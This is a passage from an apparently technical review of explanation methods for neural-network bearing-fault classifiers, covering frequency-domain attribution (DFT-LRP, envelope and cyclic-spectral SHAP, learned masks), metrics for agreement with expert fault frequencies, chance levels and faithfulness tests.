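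| SHAP | Output only | Values from other recordings | Up to $2^d$ subsets, fewer with sampling |

### How the baseline changes the answer

The choice of baseline can change how much of a classifier's score is attributed to each frequency. Suppose the score for "outer-ring fault" is $3p+2s$, where $p$ is the amplitude at BPFO and $s$ the amplitude at the shaft frequency. In a faulty recording both are 1, so the score is 5. Against a baseline of zero, IG, LIME and SHAP all attribute 3 points to BPFO and 2 to the shaft frequency. If the baseline is instead an average healthy recording from the same machine, with $p=0.1$ and $s=1$, BPFO gets 2.7 points and the shaft frequency gets none, because its amplitude is the same in both recordings.

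The zero baseline explains why the score is higher than it would be for a motionless machine, and the healthy baseline explains why it is higher than it would be for a healthy one. Both explanations are correct, but the second is closer to what an engineer wants to know, provided the healthy recordings come from the same machine at the same speed and load. If they come from a different bearing, as in the CWRU data, the map reflects every other difference between the two bearings as well as the fault.

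A suitable baseline also lets a map show reliance on a missing peak. Suppose the score for "healthy" is $4-3p$ and the recording has no amplitude at BPFO ($p = 0$). A zero baseline gives BPFO no relevance, but replacement values from recordings with an average $p$ of 0.5 give it a relevance of 1.5. For a classifier with a "healthy" label, this is a good reason to prefer SHAP with replacements from real data, or IG with a faulty recording as its baseline.

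Kechris and colleagues point out that once the method works on frequencies, the baseline can also be the same recording with selected components filtered out. An engineer could remove the modulation at BPFO and its multiples and leave everything else alone. By completeness, the IG scores then add up to the resulting drop in the classifier's score, and they divide this drop among the harmonics. This tests whether the classifier relied on BPFO in this recording about as directly as any comparison can.

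### Why scores on single samples are unreadable

A single sample has no frequency. At 12,000 samples per second, one cycle of a 3,900 Hz oscillation spans about three samples, and every frequency in the signal contributes to each of them. *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* shows typical time-domain maps for a network that correctly identified a bearing fault, and reports that the maps hardly show how it did so.

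Kechris and colleagues demonstrate the problem on a network they built by hand so that they knew how it worked. It separates slow oscillations (around 1 Hz) from faster ones (around 4 Hz) with two filters, one passing frequencies below 2.5 Hz and the other those above. It then sets negative values to zero and averages. IG on time samples repeatedly highlights certain moments in both classes but doesn't show why they matter. IG on frequencies highlights only 1 Hz for the first class and only 4 Hz for the second. This result can be derived exactly. If the oscillation has amplitude $a$ and the filter multiplies that frequency by $b$, the output is $ab/\pi$, and the frequency map assigns all of it to the oscillation's frequency.

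The Fourier transform of a time-domain relevance map shows how quickly the scores rise and fall, not which frequencies contributed to the classifier's output. The SHEP paper describes earlier studies of machine faults that computed explanations in the time domain and then transformed them in this way. For example, suppose a detector multiplies the signal by a 100 Hz cosine and sums the products. If the signal is also a 100 Hz cosine, the score for each sample is the square of a cosine, which oscillates at 200 Hz around a constant. The Fourier transform of the map has peaks at 0 and 200 Hz and nothing at 100 Hz, the only frequency the detector responds to.

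### Putting an inverse transform in front of the network

The way round this is to change what counts as the input. Let $T$ be a transform that splits a recording into a representation $z$ that an engineer can read, such as a spectrum, and a remainder $r$ with whatever else is needed to rebuild the recording. The inverse transform puts the two back together. Attaching it to the front of the trained network $f$ gives a new function:

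$$\tilde f(z;r)=f\big(T^{-1}(z,r)\big)$$

The engineer computes $z$ and $r$ for the recording, holds $r$ fixed, and applies the explanation method to $\tilde f$ with $z$ as the input. The method then assigns its scores to the entries of $z$. The network needs no retraining because it receives the same samples as before and gives the same score.

This works for IG, LIME and SHAP, and for LRP if it has a rule for the added step. It doesn't work for Grad-CAM, which scores positions in an inner layer, because in a network trained on raw signals those positions correspond to moments in time even with a step added before the first layer. Grad-CAM can score frequencies only if the network was trained on time-frequency images.

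### The Fourier spectrum

Vielhaben and colleagues applied this idea to LRP and called the result DFT-LRP, after the discrete Fourier transform. The derivation takes only a few lines. A recording of $N$ samples is a sum of cosines, each with an amplitude $A_k$ and a phase $\varphi_k$ (its position in the cycle when the recording starts):

$$x_n=\sum_kA_k\cos\Big(\frac{2\pi kn}{N}+\varphi_k\Big)$$

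This sum is itself a layer of a network, with the frequency components as inputs and the time samples as outputs. The contribution of component $k$ to sample $n$ is simply its term in the sum. Ordinary LRP has already given each sample a relevance $R_n$, so the general rule can take one more step back:

$$R_k=\sum_n\frac{A_k\cos(2\pi kn/N+\varphi_k)}{x_n}\,R_n$$

The formula divides each sample's relevance among the frequencies in proportion to what they contributed to that sample. The numerators sum to $x_n$ over all $k$, so the total relevance stays the same. For the 100 Hz detector, $R_n/x_n$ is the detector's own cosine, and the formula correctly puts all the relevance at 100 Hz. Samples close to zero would make the division unstable, so Vielhaben and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator.

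Vielhaben and colleagues tested the method on synthetic signals made of many sinusoids plus noise. A small network identified which of four particular frequencies were present with at least 99.7 percent accuracy. The correct frequencies received 94 percent of the positive relevance with little noise and 80 percent with heavy noise. IG did equally well, while the plain gradient reached only about half. When they used short-time spectra instead, the share in the low-noise test fell to 80 percent for windows half as long as the signal and to 36 percent for windows a tenth as long. Short windows blur neighbouring frequencies together, which also blurs the relevance map.

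In another experiment, they added low-frequency noise to all recordings of the spoken word "zero", so that a network trained to recognise digits could use the noise as a shortcut. The trained network labelled 98 percent of recordings with added noise as "zero", whatever the digit. In the time domain, the only sign of the shortcut was some relevance in the silences before and after the word. In the frequency domain, the relevance was concentrated below 50 Hz, where there is little speech.

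The Fourier version of SHAP scores the power at each frequency and keeps the phases the same in every altered copy. But the phases matter in a bearing signal. In the simulated fault with 110 impacts per second, the components at 3,850 and 3,960 Hz and their neighbours produce sharp bursts only because they come into step 110 times a second. With the same amplitudes and random phases, the spectrum would look identical but the bursts would disappear. If a classifier responds to the bursts, no frequency's score includes the part of its response that depends on the shared phases. DFT-LRP and IG work with complex numbers that contain both amplitude and phase, so they don't formally hold the phases fixed. However, IG with a zero baseline only scales up all the components together, each with its original phase, so it doesn't test a different timing either.

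For a bearing, the Fourier map can give weight only to frequencies physically present in the signal. With a pit in the outer ring, those are mainly frequencies around the carrier. Even a classifier that detected the repetition at BPFO perfectly would produce a map with most of its weight near the 3,900 Hz carrier and almost none at BPFO. Comparing that map with a reference set of fault frequencies would wrongly suggest that the classifier had ignored them.

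### The envelope spectrum

*Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* moves the scores to the envelope spectrum, where the engineer would look. The Hilbert transform $\hat x(t)$, which is already part of the envelope calculation, makes it possible to write any signal as an outline multiplied by a rapid oscillation:

$$x(t)=e(t)\cos\theta(t)$$

Here $e(t)$ is the envelope and $\theta(t)$ the angle of the complex number $x(t)+i\hat x(t)$, which advances by one full turn in each cycle of the ringing. The representation $z$ is the envelope spectrum $E$, the Fourier transform of $e$, and the remainder is $\theta$. To rebuild the signal, the computer transforms $E$ back into an envelope and multiplies it by the stored cosine:

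$$\tilde f(E;\theta)=f\big(\mathcal F^{-1}(E)\cos\theta\big)$$

Since $\theta$ is fixed and the inverse Fourier transform is linear, the added steps amount to one extra linear layer at the front of the network. So any method designed for neural networks can score that layer's inputs. The paper uses IG, LIME, Shapley values and GradSHAP, a relative of IG that averages over several baselines.

The map has no entry for the carrier frequency, at which the housing rings, because that frequency is contained in $\theta$. If the classifier relied on the carrier, the carrier's share of the score goes to envelope frequencies, so the map shows no gap.

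This can produce a convincing match even for a classifier that doesn't distinguish fault frequencies from any others. Suppose we apply a classifier that only measures a recording's energy to the simulated fault without noise. The energy is very nearly a sum of parts, one for each envelope frequency, each proportional to the squared amplitude at that frequency. IG with a zero baseline returns exactly these parts. With the simulated decay rate and 110 impacts per second, about 24 percent of the relevance falls on the constant part of the envelope and 76 percent on 110 Hz and its multiples. An engineer comparing this map with the reference set would see excellent agreement. The map is correct, since removing the modulation at 110 Hz would lower the energy and therefore the score. But modulation of the same strength at 90 Hz would have raised the score just as much.

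The envelope version described in the SHEP paper also holds the constant part fixed. For this classifier, only the fault frequency and its multiples would then have any relevance.

A smaller problem is that the altered signals may not have the intended envelope spectrum. An envelope can't be negative, but removing some components from an envelope spectrum often makes the corresponding curve dip below zero. Multiplying this curve by the original cosine gives a signal with a different envelope. The explanation method will still return scores, but they will be based partly on the network's outputs for these mismatched signals.

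### Scoring carrier and modulation together

CS-SHAP avoids having to choose between the two frequencies. Its transform produces a map with the carrier frequency $f$ on one axis and the modulation frequency $\alpha$ on the other (CS stands for cyclic-spectral). It first computes short-time spectra, which show how the power at each frequency changes over time. It then takes a second Fourier transform along the time axis:

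$$\mathrm{CS}(f,\alpha)=\int\big|\mathrm{STFT}(f,t)\big|^2e^{-i2\pi\alpha t}\,dt$$

STFT is the short-time Fourier transform. Ringing at 3,900 Hz that restarts 110 times a second appears at $f=3{,}900$ and $\alpha=110$ Hz, with further peaks at multiples of 110 Hz. A steady hum appears at $\alpha=0$ because its power doesn't vary. The remainder consists of the phases of the short-time spectra. To convert back to a signal, the computer inverts the second transform, takes the square root, restores the phases and inverts the short-time transform. Replacing some entries can make the power negative, so the software needs a rule for the square root in that case.

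The windows must be shorter than the interval between impacts, or the bursts merge. In the CWRU data, inner-ring impacts are about 74 samples apart at 12,000 samples per second. A 64-sample window fits between them and gives carrier bins 187.5 Hz wide. The spacing on the modulation axis depends on the length of the whole segment, so it remains 6 Hz for a 2,000-sample segment.

The squared power gives CS-SHAP an advantage that Chen and colleagues don't discuss. The entry at $\alpha=0$ is the total energy at a carrier frequency, so for the classifier that measures only energy, nearly all the relevance would fall on $\alpha=0$ and almost none on 110 Hz. The map would show that the classifier used the ringing but not its repetition.

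To test the method, Chen and colleagues simulated signals for three classes, each built from two series of decaying impacts and noise of equal power.

| Component | Carrier (kHz) | Modulation (Hz) | Present in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1.5 | 50 | All three classes |
| Random | 1 to 4 | 20 to 200 | Healthy |
| Fault 1 | 2.5 | 100 | Fault 1 |
| Fault 2 | 3.5 | 125 | Fault 2 |

A convolutional network trained on 70 percent of the 15,000 signals correctly labelled all but one of the remaining 4,500 (99.98 percent). A correct explanation should give the shared component no relevance, because it is the same in every class. Each fault's component should count towards that fault and against the other two classes. In a healthy signal, the absence of both fault components should count towards the healthy class.

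Grad-CAM gave a coarse map with no usable pattern. SHAP on time samples picked out some impact times but didn't show how they related to the label. Every version of SHAP that scored frequencies recovered the classifier's main logic. On the Fourier spectrum, SHAP gave the shared component no relevance and attributed the "healthy" label to the absence of the two fault carriers. The time-frequency version gave a similar but coarser result. The envelope version recovered the same logic from the modulation frequencies, but also gave some credit to the presence of the random component. CS-SHAP recovered it from the carrier and modulation frequencies together, with only a small contribution from the random component.

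This is good evidence that translating the scores into frequencies makes them readable, and that replacement values from real data let SHAP credit the absence of a component. It is weaker evidence that two axes are better than one, because no two of the fixed components share a carrier or a modulation frequency, so either frequency alone can identify each one. Chen and colleagues also judged the maps by eye, on one example signal per class.

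The simulation also falls short as known truth because Chen and colleagues knew how the classes differ, but not how the network told them apart. Fault 1 always combines a 2.5 kHz carrier with 100 Hz modulation, so a network might have learned only the carrier. The random component makes that unlikely, because about one healthy signal in 15 has a carrier within 100 Hz of 2.5 kHz, and as many have one near 3.5 kHz. A network that ignored the modulation would probably have mislabelled many of these, but this one made a single mistake. Without such a component, as in recordings from a single machine, it would be impossible to tell from the accuracy which of the two frequencies mattered.

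### Learning which frequencies are enough

Another group of methods hides parts of the spectrum and observes whether the label survives. FreqRISE, by Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024), in *FreqRISE*, does this at random. It deletes about half of the frequencies, transforms what is left back into a signal and records the classifier's output. After $N$ such masks, the relevance of a frequency is roughly the average output over the masks that kept it:

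$$\hat R=\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb E[M]}\sum_{n=1}^{N}f(x^{M_n})\,M_n$$

Each mask $M_n$ is a list of ones and zeros, and $x^{M_n}$ is the signal that remains after masking. The method needs no gradients, but it took 3,000 model calls per signal in a synthetic test and 10,000 for speech. Because it averages random outputs, unimportant frequencies never get a score of exactly zero, so the map needs a cut-off to be readable.

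The synthetic test used the same kind of signals as Vielhaben and colleagues. For a network trained on nearly clean signals, IG, LRP and FreqRISE all ranked the right frequencies highest at least 99 percent of the time. For a network trained on noisy signals, FreqRISE still scored 100 percent, but LRP fell to 64 percent and IG to 52. Both networks labelled every test signal correctly, so an engineer who used only IG on the second network could not have told from its accuracy that about half of the top frequencies were wrong.

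FLEXtime, which Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024), in *FLEXtime*, developed next, learns one good mask instead of sampling thousands. It splits the signal into $L$ frequency bands with filters $h_l$ and gives each band a weight $m_l$ between 0 and 1. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to minimize

$$D\big(f(x),f(x^m)\big)+\lambda\max\Big(\frac1L\sum_lm_l-r,\ 0\Big),\qquad x^m=\sum_{l=1}^{L}m_l\,(h_l*x)$$

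The term $D$ grows when the classifier's output for the masked signal differs from its output for the original. The other term penalizes masks that keep more than a small share $r$ of the bands, typically 5 to 15 percent. Brüsch and colleagues chose bands over single Fourier components because a real vibration rarely coincides with one bin, and setting single bins to zero can add artefacts to the signal.

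Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers*, extended the idea to masks over time and frequency. They tested it on artificial telephone keypad tones, where two frequencies identify the key and up to four others are distractions. The two entries each method scored highest were correct 97 percent of the time for the learned masks, 93 percent for FreqRISE and 84 percent for LRP. On recordings of speech and sleep, no method was best by every measure.

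The choice of domain matters just as much for bearings. Sixteen equal bands over the range of a 12,000-sample-per-second recording are each 375 Hz wide, which is narrow enough to find a carrier band but too wide to separate BPFO from BPFI. Separating them would require learning the mask over the envelope spectrum or the CS map. A learned mask also shows only which small set of frequencies is enough to keep the label. If a classifier can use either BPFO or its second multiple, the mask may keep one and drop the other, so a harmonic missing from the mask could still be one the classifier uses.

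### Choosing a domain for each fault

The domain should be the one in which the fault has its own entry.

| Fault | Suitable domain | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Imbalance, misalignment | Fourier spectrum, in multiples of shaft speed | Timing is not scored |
| Even gear wear | Fourier spectrum, in multiples of shaft speed | Damage to a single tooth may average out |
| Cracked gear tooth | CS map, or Fourier spectrum of a long segment | Short segments merge the sidebands |
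| Pit in a bearing ring | CS map, or envelope and Fourier spectra together | The envelope alone hides the carrier |
| Single events, changing speed | Time-frequency map | Coarse in frequency |

Imbalance and uniform gear wear need no envelope map. In *Explainable Anomaly Detection with Neural Networks for Gear Condition Monitoring*, Herwig, Borghesani and colleagues (2025) ran a pair of gears until they were badly worn and trained a network on only the first 15 percent of the recordings. They resampled each signal by shaft angle, averaged it over many revolutions, and gave the network the resulting spectrum, so SHAP could score the multiples of the shaft frequency without an added transform. In the later recordings, the nineteenth multiple dominated the scores. The input gear has 19 teeth, so this multiple is the meshing frequency, where an engineer would expect uniform wear to show.

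For a pit in a bearing ring, an engineer with enough computing power should use the CS map, because it separates the ringing from the repetition. Otherwise, the engineer can compute an envelope map and a Fourier map of the same recording, which takes less computation. If the Fourier map has all its weight in one narrow carrier band, high relevance at BPFO in the envelope map could come from a classifier that only measures energy in that band.

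Kechris and colleagues warn that maps computed in a badly chosen domain still look clean but may be misleading. The reference set should therefore include the choice of domain, baseline and segment length alongside the frequencies.

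## Scoring the match between the explanation and the expert's frequencies

Once the relevance map and the reference set share a frequency axis, engineers usually compare them by plotting one over the other. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* that a relevance map has no theoretical value to compare it with, so an expert typically judges its physical plausibility by eye.

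Inspecting a plot of the relevance map can reveal peaks that nobody listed, but it is a poor way to estimate how much of the relevance lies where the expert expects it. For example, a map might have 8,000 frequency bins, about as many as a Paderborn segment of 16,000 samples gives, with a score of 1 at BPFO and 0.01 in every other bin. The plot would show a single clean line at BPFO, but the faint scores add up to about 80, so the line holds little more than 1 percent of the total. The plot can't show whether the faint scores are noise from the explanation method or the classifier is responding to the whole band.

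Readers also see only the maps that someone chose to print. In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, a study of cancer classifiers for mammograms, Jaheen (2026) chose as an example the image in each group whose score was closest to the group's median. A vibration study could easily do the same, but even a typical example doesn't show how much the other maps differ from it.

### The share of relevance on the expert's frequencies

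*Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* proposes two scores. Let $\phi_i$ be the relevance of bin $i$ in the envelope spectrum and $I$ the set of bins inside the expert's tolerance windows. The Informative Attribution Share (IAS) is the part of the total relevance that falls inside the windows, ignoring signs:

$$\mathrm{IAS}=\frac{\sum_{i\in I}|\phi_i|}{\sum_i|\phi_i|}$$

The Informative Signal-to-Noise Ratio (ISNR) compares squared scores inside and outside the windows, in decibels:

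$$\mathrm{ISNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_{i\in I}\phi_i^2}{\sum_{i\notin I}\phi_i^2}$$

The paper adds the ISNR because the IAS can be misleadingly low when the windows contain very few of the bins or the map is noisy. At 1,500 revolutions per minute, the Paderborn windows for BPFO and its ten harmonics contain about 50 of the 8,000 bins. For the map with one clean line, the IAS is then 0.02, which looks like almost no agreement, but the ISNR is about 1 dB, which means the squared relevance is slightly greater inside the windows than outside.

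Squaring can let a few large scores decide the result. Even without squaring, *Restricting the Flow*, a 2020 paper on image classifiers, found that a few pixels with extreme scores could dominate the sum and make a crude method look best. The paper instead counted how many of the $n$ highest-scoring pixels fell inside a region of $n$ pixels. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, call this relevance rank accuracy. This measure suits objects in photographs better than lines in a spectrum. A steady fault peak occupies a bin or two, whereas the window around the eleventh multiple of BPFO in the CWRU data is 47 Hz wide, so most of the window would lack high scores even if the classifier relied on exactly the right peaks.

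Neither the IAS nor the ISNR depends on the sign of the relevance. If a classifier treated a peak at BPFO as evidence against an outer-ring fault, both scores would be just as high as if it treated the peak as evidence for one. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) uses absolute values because it tests only where a method's scores fall, but an engineer also cares about their sign.

Discarding the negative scores makes the IAS more misleading. Suppose a map has a score of +2 at BPFO, and +1 and −5 at two unrelated frequencies. The IAS is 2/8, or 0.25. Without the negative score it rises to 2/3, although the strongest influence on the classifier was an unrelated frequency that lowered the output. It is better to supplement the IAS with a signed version, which adds the scores inside the windows with their signs and divides by the same total of absolute scores. The result here is +0.25. It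 would be −0.25 if the score at BPFO were −2, meaning that the classifier counted BPFO as evidence against the fault.

All these scores measure plausibility, or how well a map fits what an expert expects. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that an expert's annotation is only a stand-in for the evidence a model used. If a classifier relies on features the expert did not mark, a map that correctly shows them will score badly.

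### Overlap scores

Overlap scores turn the map into a yes-or-no region before comparing it with the reference set. Let $S$ be the part of the map above a threshold and $B$ the expert's frequency bands. Intersection over union (IoU) and coverage are

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|S\cap B|}{|S\cup B|},\qquad \mathrm{Coverage}=\frac{|S\cap B|}{|B|}$$

Coverage alone means little, because a map that marks everything has a coverage of 1. IoU penalizes marking areas outside the reference region, but Arras and colleagues object that it favours maps that fill the whole region, even though a classifier may need only part of it.

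The threshold can remove most of a map's relevance. Suppose BPFO has a score of 1 and ten unrelated bins have 0.55 each. A threshold of 0.6 leaves only BPFO, so all the remaining relevance lies inside the expert's bands, even though BPFO held only 15 percent of the original total. Smoothing can also move relevance into the bands. With the 6 Hz bins of a short CWRU segment, the seventh multiple of the shaft frequency is at 210 Hz, just below the window around twice BPFO. Averaging each bin with its two neighbours moves a third of the relevance at 210 Hz to 216 Hz, which is inside the window.

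*Multi-Wavelet Fusion Transformer with Token-to-Spectrum Traceback* (2026) makes several of these choices and reports an IoU of about 0.8. Its method discards negative scores, divides a 256-by-256-pixel time-frequency image into 16-by-16-pixel patches, smooths the result by interpolation, and keeps the points above 0.6. The paper does not state the bands' tolerance. If the frequency axis runs evenly from 0 to 6,000 Hz, one row of pixels covers 23 Hz and one patch covers 375 Hz. A 2 percent window around BPFO would then be less than a fifth of a row high, and a map this coarse could overlap well only with much wider bands.

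The comparison is also difficult because the image's frequency axis shows carrier frequencies, while the reference bands sit at the fault frequencies and their low multiples. The paper describes the maps for inner-ring faults as concentrated in high-frequency resonance bands, which is hard to reconcile with a close overlap at BPFI. It cautions that overlap shows consistency with the expected frequencies, not that those frequencies caused the decision.

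Even a random map partly overlaps the bands. If the bands cover half of an image and the map marks a random half, coverage will average 0.5 and IoU about a third. *What You See is What You Classify* (2022) shows readers the range of scores by listing its results alongside those of masks filled entirely with 0, 0.5 or 1 and of a perfect mask. These reference scores take almost no effort to compute, and any vibration study could include them.

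### Working out the chance level

For the IAS, the simplest chance level is the share that a completely uniform map would get, which equals the share of the axis inside the windows. If the tolerance is $\delta$ on each side, the window around the $k$-th multiple of a fault frequency $f$ is $2\delta kf$ wide. With $L$ lines (the fault frequency and its next $L-1$ multiples) on an axis that runs from 0 to $F$, the windows cover

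$$c=\frac{2\delta f\,(1+2+\dots+L)}{F}=\frac{\delta f\,L(L+1)}{F}$$

For the CWRU bearing at 30 revolutions per second, $f$ is 107.55 Hz, and $\delta$ is 0.02. An envelope spectrum from 0 to 1,000 Hz contains nine lines, so the windows cover $0.02\times107.55\times90=193.6$ Hz, or about 19 percent of the axis. Counting the 6 Hz bins of a short segment gives 32 out of 167, also 19 percent. If the axis runs to 6,000 Hz and the engineer uses eleven lines, the windows cover $0.02\times107.55\times132=283.9$ Hz, or about 5 percent. An IAS of 0.20 is therefore about what a uniform map would score on the short axis, and about four times what it would score on the long one.

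The table adds the Paderborn bearings, for which the axis runs to 32,000 Hz.

| Bearing and speed | Axis (Hz) | Lines | Uniform IAS | Uniform ISNR | An IAS of 0.20, relative to uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWRU, 1,800 rpm | 0–1,000 | 9 | 0.194 | −6.2 dB | 1.0 times |
| CWRU, 1,800 rpm | 0–6,000 | 11 | 0.047 | −13.0 dB | 4.2 times |
| Paderborn, 1,500 rpm | 0–32,000 | 11 | 0.0063 | −22.0 dB | 32 times |
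| Paderborn, 900 rpm | 0–32,000 | 11 | 0.0038 | −24.2 dB | 53 times |

*Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* gives no chance level for either score. An ISNR of 0 dB means that the windows hold half of the squared relevance, and a uniform map on the Paderborn axis scores −22 dB, so a negative ISNR doesn't by itself show that the classifier ignored the expert's frequencies. The table also shows that an uninformative map would score 40 percent lower at 900 revolutions per minute than at 1,500 because the windows are narrower, so any comparison between the two speeds has to correct for this.

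Jaheen's energy lift builds the correction into the score. It is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of average relevance inside the expert's region to average relevance outside it, so a uniform map scores 0 whatever the region's size, and each additional bit means the ratio doubles. In the CWRU example, an IAS of 0.20 corresponds to less than 0.1 bits on the short axis and 2.3 bits on the long one. The correction is incomplete because the highest possible score still rises as the windows shrink.

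Even attribution maps that contain no information about the signal are rarely uniform, because the network's layers, the patches or the smoothing give them a texture. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, therefore measure the chance level instead of calculating it. They generate random maps on the same grid as the real ones, apply the same threshold and scoring procedure, and average the scores. For heart ultrasound recordings, the chance level was 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, whose hearts take up less of the picture.

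A single score can also be high by chance. A map that puts all its weight on one random bin of the short CWRU axis has an IAS of 1 about one time in five and 0 otherwise. An IAS of 1 on a single signal would therefore be weak evidence, even though the average is the same 0.19.

### Comparisons stricter than a uniform map

A uniform map is easy to beat because the envelope spectrum of a faulty bearing has its energy concentrated at the fault frequency and its multiples, and any method that multiplies amplitude by sensitivity will tend to follow that spectrum. A fairer comparison treats the signal's own envelope spectrum as a relevance map and scores it in the same windows.

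The classifier that measures only a signal's energy has no preference among modulation frequencies, but it can appear to strongly prefer the expert's, depending on the reference level. On the simulated fault with 110 impacts per second and no noise, its integrated gradients map is the energy distribution of the envelope. The fundamental and its next ten multiples hold about 68 percent of that energy. On an axis up to 6,000 Hz, this is about 14 times the uniform level, but relative to the signal's own energy it is exactly 1. Leaving the constant part of the envelope out of the map would raise the IAS to 0.90 with no change to the classifier or the signal.

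Jaheen makes the equivalent comparison for mammograms, using a map of small bright spots made without a classifier. For vibration, the engineer should score both the amplitudes and their squares, since some explanation methods tend to follow the amplitudes and others the squares. The comparison has little power when the fault peaks are so strong that nearly all the energy is inside the windows, so recordings with other prominent peaks are more informative.

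This also affects how to read the split in *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* between detectable and undetectable faults. The paper's threshold rule separates them by envelope energy in the same windows, so a map that merely copied the spectrum would score higher on the detectable faults.

Another control is to move the windows to a made-up fault frequency. For the CWRU bearing at 30 revolutions per second, 94 Hz works well. Windows around its first four multiples (94, 188, 282 and 376 Hz), as wide in hertz as those for BPFO, contain no multiple of the shaft frequency, BPFO or BPFI. If a map has as much relevance in these windows as in those at the first four multiples of BPFO, its relevance is probably just concentrated at low frequencies. An engineer can try several dozen made-up frequencies, leave out those that coincide with real components, and rank BPFO among the rest by relevance.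 The segments must be long enough for every window to contain frequency bins. This control doesn't detect a map that copies the signal, because the signal has a peak at BPFO (107.5 Hz) and none at 94 Hz.

Windows at BPFI are a stricter control for an outer-ring fault, provided the engineer leaves out multiples of BPFI that coincide with multiples of BPFO. Relevance at BPFI isn't always a mistake, though, since a classifier might use the absence of an inner-ring peak as evidence of an outer-ring fault.

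For the last control, the engineer computes a second map of the same recording for a different label, "inner-ring fault", and scores it on the outer-ring reference set. If the score is just as high, the agreement has little to do with the label. *READ* (2026), which tests explanations of video classifiers, also compares each map with one for a randomly chosen class. Arras and colleagues warn that such maps may legitimately look alike, because a classifier detects the features of all classes before weighing them at the end. With only two labels, the control can fail completely. If the classifier's score for "healthy" is its score for "faulty" with the sign reversed, the two maps differ only in sign and their IAS is identical.

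### From single signals to a whole classifier

*Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* scores a classifier by computing the IAS and the ISNR for each signal, then averaging each metric across signals. This stops signals with large relevance values from dominating the result. But an average of 0.5 could mean that every signal scored 0.5, or that half scored 0.9 and half scored 0.1. In the second case, the classifier may have two different ways of recognizing the fault. A histogram of the scores, each divided by its own signal's chance level, would distinguish the two cases.

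The choice of signals matters as much as the formula. The paper scored each network on 200 signals from the training data and 200 from the slower shaft speed, all drawn from signals that network had labelled as faulty. The networks were therefore tested on different signals, and one that detects only the clearest faults would get the easiest set. Signals labelled as faulty also include false alarms, where there is no outer-ring damage. It is better to score all networks on the same signals and report correct detections, false alarms and missed faults separately. For a missed fault, the engineer should also state which label the map explains, because the maps for "healthy" and "outer-ring fault" explain different outputs.

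Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining a map's colour channels and reported the best result for each explanation method and score. They also left out images for which Grad-CAM gave an empty map. They were comparing explanation methods and openly allowed this tuning. Either step would inflate the agreement in a claim about a classifier.

The two hundred signals also carry less information than two hundred independent ones would. Almost all the faulty signals in the training data come from six artificially damaged bearings, and each bearing supplies 320 segments at every combination of speed and load. Segments from one bearing resemble each other, so a confidence interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow. Jaheen had several images per patient and handled the same problem by resampling patients instead of images. The equivalent here is to resample bearings, which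 will correctly give a wide interval because there are only six.

Retraining a network can also change its score. Han and Kim trained one network three times with different random starting points. Its accuracy hardly changed, but its overlap with the expert's outline ranged from 0.46 to 0.52. In Jaheen's data, the difference in Grad-CAM scores between dense and non-dense breasts varied as much between repeated trainings as between network designs. Comparing how well two designs agree with the expert therefore requires several trained copies of each.

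Even a stable difference in agreement may not correspond to an equal difference in reliance. Han and Kim compared two networks whose explanations overlapped with the part of the heart an expert had outlined at 3.55 and 4.20 times the chance level, a gap of 18 percent. They then replaced either the outlined part or an equally large area elsewhere. Replacing the outlined part changed the output twice as much as replacing the other area for the network with the lower overlap, and six times as much for the other network.

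### What to report

The name of a score is not enough to identify it. *Attribution Through the Decoder* uses "attribution mass ratio" for two quantities with different definitions and warns readers not to compare their values. A report of agreement should state:

- the reference set, with its harmonics, tolerances and signal processing, and whether the engineer fixed it before seeing the maps;
- the explanation method, its baseline, the range of the frequency axis, and whether the map includes frequency zero;
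- the formula for the score, including any threshold or smoothing and the treatment of negative values;
- the chance level, and the scores of the signal's own spectrum, false fault frequencies and a different label;
- the number of signals and bearings, how the engineer selected them, and separate results for correct and wrong predictions;
- the spread of scores across signals, bearings and retrained networks.

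## Testing whether the explanation describes the model or only the signal

An agreement score compares a relevance map with the expert's frequencies. The map is the only link between the score and the classifier, so a high score is evidence about the classifier only if the map is faithful, meaning that it correctly shows what the classifier's output depends on. Agreement scores measure only plausibility, which is how correct the map looks to an expert.

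A map can be faithful to the classifier without showing the features an expert expects, and it can show those features without being faithful. Suppose a classifier detects outer-ring faults only by how strongly the housing rings at 3,900 Hz. A map with all its weight at 3,900 Hz would be faithful, even if an engineer hoped to see BPFO. A map with a clean line at BPFO would match the engineer's expectation but misrepresent the classifier. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) describes the medical equivalent. A heatmap can highlight a tumour even though altering that region hardly changes the prediction, and a faithful heatmap can be clinically useless because the model relies on something other than the disease.

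Maps of bearing signals can easily be plausible but wrong. The engineer reads the strongest peaks in the envelope spectrum, and maps that multiply amplitude by sensitivity tend to follow the same peaks. Even if the sensitivities were random numbers, the map would still roughly highlight those peaks. It would then match the engineer's reading because both follow the signal, whatever the classifier does.

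### A task with a known answer

Mey and Neufeld tested three explanation methods on artificial signals, so that they knew how the classes differed. Each signal contained a sine wave of steadily rising frequency, like the vibration of a shaft running up to speed, and two sine waves at higher, constant frequencies, like structural resonances. They clipped the rising sine wave at −0.7 and 0.7 in the "cut-off" class and left it whole in the "normal" class. Both classes contained the constant-frequency waves, so a correct explanation should assign them no importance.

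Clipping flattens the tops of the wave, which creates components at multiples of its frequency. The component at three times the frequency has about 11 percent of the wave's original amplitude, and the component at the original frequency loses about 19 percent. A network could use either change, so the known answer is a better guide to what a map should leave out than to what it should highlight.

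Mey and Neufeld trained one network on spectra and another on spectra rescaled by shaft speed. Both labelled every test signal correctly. The maps for the first network looked like this:

| Method | "Cut-off" signals | "Normal" signals | Constant tones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Multiples of the rising sine | Areas with no information about the class | Ignored |
| LRP | More of the multiples | The rising sine | Highlighted in both classes |
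| Modified LIME | Band just above the rising sine | The same band | Ignored |

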